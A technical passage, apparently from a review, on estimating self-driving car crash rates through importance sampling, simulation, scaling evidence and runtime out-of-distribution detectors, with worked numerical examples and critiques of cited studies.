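The taxi crashed in 14% of the simulations, but its estimated crash rate in real encounters is 0.06%. The tester got this estimate by importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then multiplying each result by that type of case's share of real encounters divided by its share of the tests. Encounters under 25 metres make up a thousandth of real encounters but a third of the tests, so each collision there counts as 0.003 of a collision. If the tester had drawn 3,000 encounters at their natural frequency, only about three would have been under 25 metres, and the tester would have had a one in six chance of seeing no collisions.

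A wrong weight can make the estimate very inaccurate. If the taxi moves to a district where delivery vans line the streets, the shortest distances might make up 1% of encounters instead of 0.1%. The collision rate would then be 0.42%, seven times the estimate, even though every simulation was correct. Another million simulations would not reveal the error, because the developer would multiply their results by the same wrong weight.

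The zero in the first row is also uncertain, because a thousand runs without a collision rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Nearly all real encounters belong in that row, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.36%. Lowering the first row's upper limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a collision, so the developer should use most of the simulations for the easiest case.

An estimate based on written scenarios gives zero weight to any scenario that nobody wrote. For example, an estimate made before December 2023 would have left out the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix unless someone had thought of that scenario.

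### Scenarios or miles

Deliberately chosen tests do not always improve a car's safety more than the same number of ordinary tests. Zhao and colleagues show this with a model from software testing. In the model, the software has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of real driving situations. If a test triggers the fault, engineers repair it completely.

Ordinary driving samples situations at their natural frequency. If each situation has a chance q of triggering the fault, the chance that the fault remains undetected after t situations is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the t tests among n types of scenario. If they run tᵢ tests of type i, each with a chance dᵢ of triggering the fault, the expected failure rate is q times the product over all n types of (1 − dᵢ) raised to the power tᵢ.

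When the fault is spread evenly over all types of situation, scenario-based testing outperforms ordinary driving only if its tests are more likely to trigger the fault. When the fault is confined to one type, the result depends on how common that type is. Suppose engineers divide 2,000 tests equally among 20 types, and the fault causes a failure in 2% of situations of its type.

| Share of real driving made up by the faulty type | Failures per 10,000 situations after ordinary driving | After scenario-based testing |
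|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 40% | Almost 0 | 11 |

Scenario-based testing does better when the faulty type makes up less than 1/n of driving (5% here) and worse when it makes up more. In this example, missing the common fault also does far more harm than missing the rare one.

Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such a fault hardly improves a single machine, but the same fault would cause about 200 failures a year in a fleet of a million cars.

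The paper concludes that scenario-based testing is generally better for finding faults and mile-based testing for judging whether a car is ready, though it allows for exceptions in both directions. A developer can reasonably use both, but should not treat a completed list of scenarios as a safety estimate, because it shows that the tests covered everything on the list and does not provide a crash rate.

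### Comparing simulation with the road

If simulated tests are easier than real driving, they produce false confidence, and if they are harder, engineers look for faults that the car does not have. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, covering both driverless and supervised systems. About three-quarters tried to reduce these differences, but only 61 measured them in more than one way, for example by comparing both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. The reviewers found that even these broader measurements did not establish which differences change whether the car passes a test. More realistic images may therefore not make the result any more reliable.

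One direct way to check a simulator is to rerun a real drive in it. Topan and colleagues keep the vehicle, software version and sensor inputs the same and compare the simulated outcome with the real one. They recommend repeating this check as the simulator and the driving software change.

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether a simulator's failure rate is close to the rate on the road. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulations raises it to 91%, which is still too low. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%). Running 50,000 simulations then gives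 an estimated near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.

That interval applies to the simulator and is much too narrow for the road. The 500 road scenarios are consistent with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and the permitted difference of 2 percentage points is more than half the measured rate. The check is weaker still for deaths, because a small road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none would match it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models.

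*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to make estimates from road drives more precise. The method simulates every drive the car has made on the road and many it has not. If the road drives look unusually easy in simulation, it adjusts the road average to compensate. With plentiful simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At a correlation of 0.9, 190 road drives combined with simulation give as precise an estimate as 1,000 road drives without it. At a correlation of 0.5, 750 are needed.

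Luo and colleagues found that the method consistently reduced uncertainty in tests on driving data and a four-legged robot. But it estimates averages, and they stress that developers must test rare extremes separately.

### Holding out a city, a season or a behaviour

To measure the effect of a shift directly, researchers leave something out of the training data and then test on it. The results are easy to misread if the versions being compared are tested on different scenes. Poh and colleagues tested each version of DiffusionDrive on a shared set of scenes and found that unfamiliar streets lowered its score by 6.1 points. If they had given each version only its own benchmark test, the loss would have appeared to be 2.1 points. Ego-MLP, which has no sensors, would even have appeared to improve by 2.3 points, probably because the two tests contained different mixes of scenes.

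*CityGen* (2026) describes a test in which models are trained on Singapore and evaluated on Boston. A comparison model trained on both cities helps separate the effect of an unfamiliar city from the difficulty of driving in Boston. The effects of season are harder to isolate, because winter changes the light, the road surface and the number of cyclists at the same time. Researchers can change behaviour more precisely by editing the traffic, as the *ControlledShifts* experiment did by deleting background road users.

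*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained planners in one simulated town and tested them in four others. Three methods had average success rates of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. The method with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. A developer choosing between them would have to decide whether success rate or collision speed matters more.

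Some benchmarks barely test whether a planner reacts to traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of the DrivoR planner with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner could still use the road layout but had no information about current cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. It scored 91.1 on the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 with its cameras.

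The planner could do this because each test lasts four seconds and begins with the car's recorded speed and acceleration. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner only had to keep braking. It also drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense. On Bench2Drive, where planners start from a standstill and complete whole simulated routes, it scored 34.7 without cameras and 61.0 with them. A benchmark can therefore keep a city out of the training data and still be a poor measure of how a planner handles unfamiliar traffic.

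### Rare events, recorded and generated

Developers also build datasets of rare events. Waymo's WOD-E2E collects recordings of challenging driving situations for end-to-end planners. Adver-City, which Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, uses a simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. These datasets help developers find faults, but developers can't estimate a crash rate from them alone because they would also need to know how often each event occurs.

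World models can produce such scenes on demand. These neural networks learn from recorded driving and generate what a car's sensors would pick up next. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, generates common and rare scenes from several camera angles. Waymo (2026) uses a world model to test its driverless system on events that its cars have rarely or never encountered, and has a version that needs less computing power for longer scenes. OmniDreams, from NVIDIA, runs in real time, so driving software can steer through a scene as the model generates it.

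A world model is also subject to distributional shift, because it too learned from recordings. It might generate a convincing picture of a flooded road but show the car starting to float at the wrong depth. The San Antonio car detected the water, so a test of that failure would have needed accurate physics more than realistic images.

There is little public evidence on how well generated tests predict real results. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that tests in its newer model, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. The lower rejection rate means that more of the generated scenes are usable. A safety assessor would want to know how often the results of a generated test and a real drive differ on whether the car fails, and neither claim includes that count.

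### Whether more data will be enough

Some developers expect larger models and more data to solve most of these problems. The best evidence comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As they used more computing power for training, prediction errors and failures in closed-loop simulation both fell along a smooth curve. They counted a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

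Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best way to use ten times more computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times more examples. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. The researchers suspect that driving needs relatively more data because cars mostly go straight, so each hour of driving includes few uncommon manoeuvres.

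Other groups have found similar trends. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study of end-to-end driving in which closed-loop results improved by roughly the same amount each time the data grew by a given factor. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated collisions fell as the training data grew. Results for reversing varied widely because it was rare, but collisions while reversing stopped after 5,000 training scenes.

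Companies that expand quickly provide a second kind of evidence. *Wayve*, an unofficial profile of the company, reports that Wayve used 500 hours of extra data to expand to the US. Injury-crash rates also vary much less between cities for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers.

Models can also adapt without local examples of human driving. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), planners trained in Singapore and then adapted to Boston and Pittsburgh did substantially better than unadapted ones. But the gains can be uneven. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, a planner trained in Boston adapted while driving in Singapore. Its collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in one district, but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in another.

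These trends may not hold for the rarest events. Waymo's curve flattened, and Baniodeh and colleagues fitted it better by adding a constant that more computing power would not remove. They suspect that the constant came from limited data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene, so it may not be a true lower limit. They also caution that their experiments covered too small a range to establish a law for driving performance. Wayve's 500 hours may be enough for learning American road signs, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours would have only a 5% chance of appearing in them.

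High benchmark scores are weak evidence too. A scaled-up model in *DriveZero* (2026) was the first end-to-end planner to beat the human drivers' score on NAVSIM. The humans had perfect marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and lost points almost entirely for slow progress. The model scored higher because it made more progress, although its safety marks were slightly lower than theirs.

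In his heavy-tail argument of 2018, Philip Koopman raised a deeper objection, that unfamiliar events may be so numerous, and each so rare, that fixing the ones a developer finds hardly reduces the total. Suppose one world has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles, and another has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A car in either world meets a surprise about once in a million miles.

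If a test fleet drives 100 million miles in each world and fixes every kind of surprise it meets, it will almost certainly fix them all in the first world. In the second world it will fix about 100 of the 100,000 kinds, which reduces the rate of surprises by 0.1%. A million cars driving a combined 50 billion miles a year in the second world would still meet about 39,000 new kinds in the first year, even if engineers fixed each one immediately.

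The IBM study is evidence that faults in real software can be distributed this way. Waymo's recalls also fit the pattern, since a towed pickup, a school bus, a flood and a police officer have little in common. Waabi, a developer of driverless trucks, argues that no amount of mileage can guarantee exposure to every dangerous event, and concludes that developers need realistic simulation. But simulation helps only with surprises that a person or a model can generate.

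Supporters of scaling can reply that a learned model does not need a separate fix for each surprise. Training on a few odd tows may help it with many others, and slowing down is a sensible response to most hazards, including ones it cannot identify. Human drivers also meet things they have never seen, and the usual target is to crash less often than they do. Waymo's record so far suggests that surprises have not cancelled out its advantage in everyday driving. The San Antonio flood is a warning against relying on a general response such as slowing down.

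The two sides disagree mainly about how much a fix for one surprise helps with others, and developers could measure this. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is roughly the share of failures so far whose kind has occurred only once. After 100 million miles without any fixes, a fleet in either of the invented worlds would have had about 100 failures. In the first world, almost every kind would have occurred several times, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second, nearly every failure would be the only one of its kind, so it would be close to 100%. Engineers would have to define the categories of failure before counting, because a detailed enough description makes every failure unique.

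## Detecting inputs the system was not trained for

However thoroughly a developer tests a car, it will eventually meet something that nobody recorded, generated or thought of. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tries to detect such inputs while the car is driving. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The methods apply to both driverless and supervised cars, but nearly all the published results come from recordings and simulators. Tesla's degradation detector has the narrower task of detecting dazzled or obscured cameras.

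Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters, which reuse the driving model's calculations, and wrappers, which add a second model. A filter takes little computation to run, but its quality depends on the model it checks.

### Confidence and energy scores

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score fᵢ for each class i. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T), where the "temperature" T is normally 1. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Sikar and Garcez (2024) explain in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* that correct answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong answers or answers to unfamiliar images. This detector needs almost no extra computation because the network has already computed the probabilities.

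However, softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores. Suppose a real cyclist gets raw scores of 12 for "cyclist" and 10 each for "pedestrian" and "car", while an unfamiliar delivery robot gets 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives both a 79% probability of being a cyclist. The energy score, E = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ/T), retains the overall size. With T = 1, it is −12.2 for the cyclist and −2.2 for the robot, and the higher value marks the robot as less familiar. This works only if unfamiliar objects get low raw scores, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure.

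ODIN raises the softmax temperature T and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the top probability. This shift usually increases that probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The method requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every frame. It also requires examples of unfamiliar data to set T and the size of the shift, and those examples may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system later encounters.

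Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which none of these scores was best across all datasets and models, although the plain highest probability did best overall.

### Distance from familiar data

Before its last layer, a network reduces each object to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features. A distance-based detector stores the average features μ of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new object with features z, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) to each class and keeps the smallest.

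Suppose two features of a pedestrian are apparent height and nearness, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Nearer people look taller, so the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Someone who is one standard deviation taller and one nearer than average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1 from the average. A figure one standard deviation taller and one farther away has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20, although both are equally far from the average in a straight line. The outlying figure might be a picture of a person on a billboard.

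With 512 features, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ takes about 262,000 multiplications per object, a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical vision network. The method assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cluster. It fails when the network gives an unfamiliar object much the same features as a familiar one, which Hodge and colleagues say can happen when the two share a texture or shape.

Chen and Wang (2025), in a master's thesis written with Volvo, monitored object detection using the straight-line distance between features. In simulated streets, detection generally got worse as the distance grew. The monitor also picked out unrelated pictures of animals, which is much easier than detecting thin fog.

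A cruder method compares the images directly. Sikar and Garcez trained a network to steer in a game-engine simulator, then brightened or darkened every pixel by up to 120 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network still steered acceptably at +40, was at its limit at +80, and had failed by +120. They also measured how much the colour histograms of two frames overlapped. For one pair, the overlap fell from 83% with no brightening to 63% at +40 and 28% at +80. For another pair, it had fallen to 37% at +40. A threshold of 50% would therefore have rejected the second pair at +40, even though the network could probably handle that much brightening.

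### Reconstruction error and disagreement

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Developers train it on familiar data and use the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², as the score, where x is the input and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The car has to run this network alongside the driving software.

De Vita and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell unusual inputs from complicated ones using reconstruction. An empty road in fog is mostly smooth grey, so an autoencoder may rebuild it almost perfectly. A busy junction on an ordinary afternoon is much harder to rebuild, even though the driving model may have trained on thousands like it.

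An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task, in the hope that they will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. A common measure of disagreement among K models is I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ), where pₖ is the set of probabilities from model k, p̄ is the average of these sets, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in bits. If an image is ambiguous and four models each give a 50% chance of a cyclist and 50% of a pedestrian, I is zero because their predictions agree. If two models give a 100% chance of a cyclist and the other two give a 100% chance of a pedestrian, I is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

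An ensemble of five models needs about five times the computing power of one model, unless the models share layers. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring during operation, though useful for checking a model before release. Models trained on the same recordings may also agree completely on a wrong answer.

### Gradient scores for trajectory prediction

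A trajectory predictor uses the recent movement of road users to predict where they will go, and its mistakes can be seen only after the predicted time has passed. In 2026, De Vita and colleagues avoided this wait by testing the predictor on movement that the car has already observed.

1. The detector splits a vehicle's recent path into an earlier and a later half.
2. The predictor's encoder, which the researchers leave unchanged, converts the earlier half and the surrounding scene into features.
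3. An added decoder forecasts the later half from these features. A loss L measures how improbable the real path was according to that forecast.
4. The score is S = ‖∂L/∂h‖, the length of the gradient of L with respect to h, the input to the decoder's last layer. It shows how strongly a change in h would affect the fit to the real path.

The researchers tested three kinds of shift. For the first, they used new cities and precipitation from the Shifts dataset. For the second, they used Argoverse, another set of recorded traffic. They removed right turns, left turns or the faster half of the paths from the training data, then treated the removed paths as unfamiliar. For the third, they trained the detector on 10,000 safe runs in a simple driving simulator and tested it on 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before impact.

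They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Gradient score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts, new cities and weather | 71.0% | 56.8% (Gaussian mixture) |
| Argoverse, right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% (isolation forest) |
| Argoverse, left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% (kernel density) |
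| Argoverse, high speeds | 79.2% | 70.8% (kernel density) |
| Simulator, merging | 99.9% | 99.9% (autoencoders) |
| Simulator, intersection | 96.1% | 67.9% (isolation forest) |
| Simulator, roundabout | 95.8% | 91.1% (isolation forest) |

Other baselines on Shifts did little or no better than guessing. Two kinds of five-model ensemble scored 52.1% and 50.9%, each slightly worse than a single model of the same kind. An autoencoder's reconstruction error scored 50.0%, and the loss L without the gradient scored 51.0%.

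On Shifts, the gradient score is a clear improvement, but 71% is still far too low to be useful on the road. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 6% of the unfamiliar scenes.

On Argoverse, unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training after they removed so much of the data. There is no way to know in advance which direction will apply, and an alarm triggered by large gradients would do worse than guessing wherever the relation is reversed.

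The simulator results are much better, perhaps because vehicles one second from a crash are already in unusual positions. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in that second and needs 16 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road. Braking at once would cut the impact speed to about 18 km/h, so even a late warning could be useful. The score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, well within the 100 milliseconds between updates at 10 Hz.

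### Vision-language models

A scene can be unusual even when every object in it is familiar, as when a lorry carries a set of traffic lights. Vision-language models may help detect such scenes because their training images and text cover far more than driving.

A vision-language model takes less computation to use if the system only compares embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts both pictures and text. If u is the embedding of a camera frame and v that of a phrase such as "a clear, open road", their cosine similarity is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). A frame with low similarity to every familiar description may warrant an alarm. Hodge and colleagues describe work by Greer and Trivedi that clusters driving images by their embeddings and treats images outside the clusters as unfamiliar. They also cite Fort and others, who detected unfamiliar classes that closely resembled the familiar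 ones with over 90% accuracy. That method needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but developers can supply names only for classes they have foreseen.

Having a language model reason about the scene takes more computation. AESOP, a system for robots by Sinha and others, compares the current situation with previous experience and uses a language model to help choose a fallback. If the model took two seconds to respond, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres in that time, so a faster detector has to run first and determine when to call the model.

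Hodge and colleagues warn that the accuracy of these models may collapse after slight noise or a minor change of domain, which are the conditions a monitor is meant to detect. The models that Ünal and colleagues tested on photographs of driving conditions missed more than a quarter of them, even in good daylight.

### False alarms by the hour

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 360 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 100,000 were dangerous and the detector caught 95% of those, it would raise about 1,050 false alarms for each true one.

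One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would have a false alarm about once every 28 hours.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, though, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause another in the next. Suppose 1% of frames still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 36 runs, averaging ten frames each. The share of runs that last at least k frames is 0.9^(k−1).

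| Consecutive alarms required | False alarms if frames are independent | With 90% persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 an hour | 36 separate runs an hour |
| 3 | One in 28 hours | 29 an hour |
| 10 | Almost never | 14 an hour |

To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, the car would have to wait for 79 consecutive alarms with this persistence, compared with 4 if frames were independent. Waiting for 79 takes 7.9 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 110 metres. Even then, a fleet of 4,488 taxis driving ten hours a day would have about 450 false alarms a day.

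Adding a different sensor would usually help more than waiting for more frames from the same one. A shadow that confuses a camera may have no effect on lidar. But a rule that requires both sensors to raise an alarm would miss glare, which affects only the camera, so the rule has to depend on the hazard.

### Comparing a batch of inputs with the training data

Some changes leave each frame looking plausible on its own. A camera may slip by one degree, or drivers in a new district may leave shorter gaps. Detecting these changes requires combining evidence from many inputs.

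A two-sample test compares a recent batch of inputs with the training data. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, SafeML II, for traffic-sign recognition. For each pixel, let F(v) be the share of training images with a brightness of v or less, and G(v) the same share in the recent batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between F and G, and the Wasserstein distance is the total area between them. If half the training images but 80% of the recent ones have a brightness of 100 or less at a given pixel, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for that pixel is at least 0.3.

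The method collects a batch of images, 15 in the experiment, and groups them by the sign the classifier recognised. It compares each group with training images of that sign, calculates a p-value for each difference by resampling the data 1,000 times, and keeps only differences with a p-value below 0.05. It then requests more data if the mismatch is small, or human help if the mismatch is large and there is time.

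In a test on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, Aslansefat and colleagues used statistical distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The classifier was right 98% of the time overall, and on 435 of 450 images of the 60 km/h sign. The Wasserstein distance gave the closest estimate in three of the five safety-critical sign classes they examined.

The p-values call for some caution because an image of 30 by 30 pixels in three colours gives 2,700 comparisons, and about 135 of them would fall below 0.05 by chance if nothing had changed. The calculation also treats the 15 images as independent, but 15 frames taken as a car approaches one sign would be near copies, and collecting 15 different 60 km/h signs might take an hour. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer may be too slow for a sudden shift, and that the method works only for classifiers.

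### Detecting a change as it happens

Sequential change detection updates the evidence of a change with each new measurement. The classic method, CUSUM, keeps a running total W. After each measurement D, it sets W to max(0, W + D − ζ), where ζ is slightly above the normal value of D. In familiar conditions, W keeps falling back to zero. After a change, W climbs until it passes a threshold b and triggers an alarm.

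Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, apply this to a predictor's errors. They found that errors in ordinary traffic switch between a low mode and a high mode, with the high mode typical of dense traffic and abrupt manoeuvres. A detector that reacted to every high error would raise constant false alarms, so their method, DC-MMD, uses pairs of successive errors, which show how the modes follow one another. It groups errors into blocks of 50 and measures the distance D between the pairs in each block and the pairs in familiar data. D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of pairs within each set with the average similarity of pairs across the two sets.

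Guo and Su tested two predictors on recordings from American highways (NGSIM), Boston and Singapore (nuScenes), and Beijing (ApolloScape). They created distributional shifts by moving points on the recorded paths by up to a metre (half a metre on average) while keeping speed and acceleration plausible. The average prediction error rose from 1.17 to 2.89 metres.

The table gives the AUROC on each dataset and, from a separate test with bell-curve errors, the worst-case average delay in time steps.

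| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 17.5 |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 26.9 |
| Gaussian-mixture CUSUM | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 36.2 |
| Classical CUSUM | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 41.4 |
| Gaussian mixture, single inputs | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 47.6 |
| Likelihood, single inputs | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 59.4 |

When the errors included more extreme values, DC-MMD's delay grew by 17% to 18%, compared with 38% to 52% for classical CUSUM. A version of CUSUM designed for unknown shifts was about as fast as DC-MMD (16.4 steps compared with 16.7), but only when its assumed shift size was correct. Guo and Su report that DC-MMD takes less than 0.01 milliseconds a step, while an ensemble takes more than 10.

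At a threshold that catches 95% of the shifts, DC-MMD has a false-positive rate of 24% on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape. The detection delays are also hard to relate to actual driving, because Guo and Su compare them at a mean time between false alarms of "about 2" without giving a unit. The unit can hardly be time steps, since their theorem sets a minimum of one block, or 50 steps.

These scores are not directly comparable with the gradient method's 71% on Shifts, because the single-input Gaussian mixture, which appears in both studies, also did better on the altered paths (62% to 74%) than on Shifts (57%). DC-MMD also has the advantage of using the predictor's real errors, but the full error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later.

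### What the guarantees assume

Guo and Su prove that the mean time to a false alarm is at least m·exp(qb), where m is the block length and q is a positive constant. They also prove that the worst-case average delay is at most mb/(√d − √a)² + m√d/(√d − √a), where d is how far the distance after the change exceeds ζ, and a reflects the noise in a block. Raising the threshold b therefore increases the bound on the delay only linearly, while the bound on the time to a false alarm grows exponentially.

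The results depend on several assumptions:

- The errors follow a two-mode Markov model before and after the change, with random switching between the modes.
- The familiar data describe the errors that the car should normally be making on its present road.
- The change is large enough. With blocks of 50, the formula for a gives at least 0.2, and the delay limit makes sense only if d is greater than a. Familiar blocks have an average distance of about 0.05, so subtle shifts fall outside the guarantee.
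- The offset is above the normal average distance. Guo and Su set it equal to that average, which leaves W with no tendency to fall, so a user who wants the exponential guarantee should set it higher.

The assumption about familiar data is the easiest to violate. Guo and Su measured the chance of switching modes at each step as 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway and 0.87 at a roundabout without signals. A detector that used highway data as its reference could flag an ordinary roundabout as a distributional shift.

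Conformal methods need no model of the errors. The developer sets aside n familiar examples and computes a score for each. A new input gets the p-value (1 + the number of those examples that score at least as high as it does) / (n + 1). If the new input is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely, the chance of a p-value of 1% or less is at most 1%. This holds for any score, even a useless one, because the guarantee limits false alarms and does not cover how many dangerous inputs the detector will catch.

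With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). At 10 frames per second, one false alarm in 100 hours means one in 3.6 million frames, so the developer would need about 3.6 million examples. A hundred hours of video contains that many frames, but they are not exchangeable, since each looks like the one before it. Examples from dry weather are also not exchangeable with frames in rain, so an alarm in rain correctly signals a change, although the change may be harmless.

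Conformal p-values can also be combined over time. Hodge and colleagues describe a method by Kaur and others that uses Fisher's formula, −2 Σ log pᵢ, to combine results from sliding windows. Three independent p-values of 5% combine to about 0.6%, which is strong evidence. Three nearly identical frames, each with a p-value of 5%, would give the same result, although they contain little more evidence than one frame.

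Another approach treats each p-value as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each input, so a p-value of 1% multiplies the total by 5 and a p-value of 100% halves it. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the car drives, which is a much stronger guarantee than a false-alarm rate per frame. The guarantee requires independent p-values. The monitor can get these by comparing each input with all the earlier ones and breaking ties at random, but only if the inputs are exchangeable. Ordinary video frames are not, so an odd but harmless billboard that gives a p-value of 1% in three frames in a row could raise the total from 1 to 125.

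### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The main objection to OOD detection is that a model often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly and can get familiar ones wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject a model's errors. The paper defines a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct, and calls all other inputs out-of-model-scope. This scope is specific to one model, so it changes whenever a software update alters the model.

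In one experiment, an image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images. Doubling the brightness reduced its accuracy to 80.4%, and tripling it reduced accuracy to 55.2%. There is no natural point at which the images become "unfamiliar". A detector that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

Even a detector that identified every unfamiliar input correctly would miss many of a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using the true labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" on 27 test sets and two networks. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because the network made those errors on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images instead differed in something such as blur or brightness.

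The result would be worse on a road, where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of images have triple brightness and that the accuracies above still hold. Per 100 images, the classifier would make 6.2 errors on ordinary images and 0.4 on bright ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch only 7% of the errors. A car's perception is far more accurate than this classifier, but the same calculation applies whenever nearly all the driving is in familiar conditions.

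A good reason to keep novelty detectors is that some errors do more harm than others. Developers have had the chance to find errors in familiar conditions and can design around them, whereas nobody knows what a model will do with something new. This does not justify reporting the detectors' scores as a measure of safety, a practice that Hodge and colleagues also criticise.

Which monitor looks best depends on whether it is judged on catching the network's errors or on detecting novel inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that one called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty. Outside-the-Box records the range of features in the training data and rejects anything outside it. They improved the monitor by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified, which raised the share of errors caught from 75%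 to 77% and left precision at 68%.

### Predicting errors directly

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second, a novelty monitor, compares each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edge detail with those of the training images. The third, an error monitor, compares values from the network's last layer with the ranges they fell in when the network was correct.

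The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 images. The last column is the share of wrong results among the images the monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Error | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
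| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

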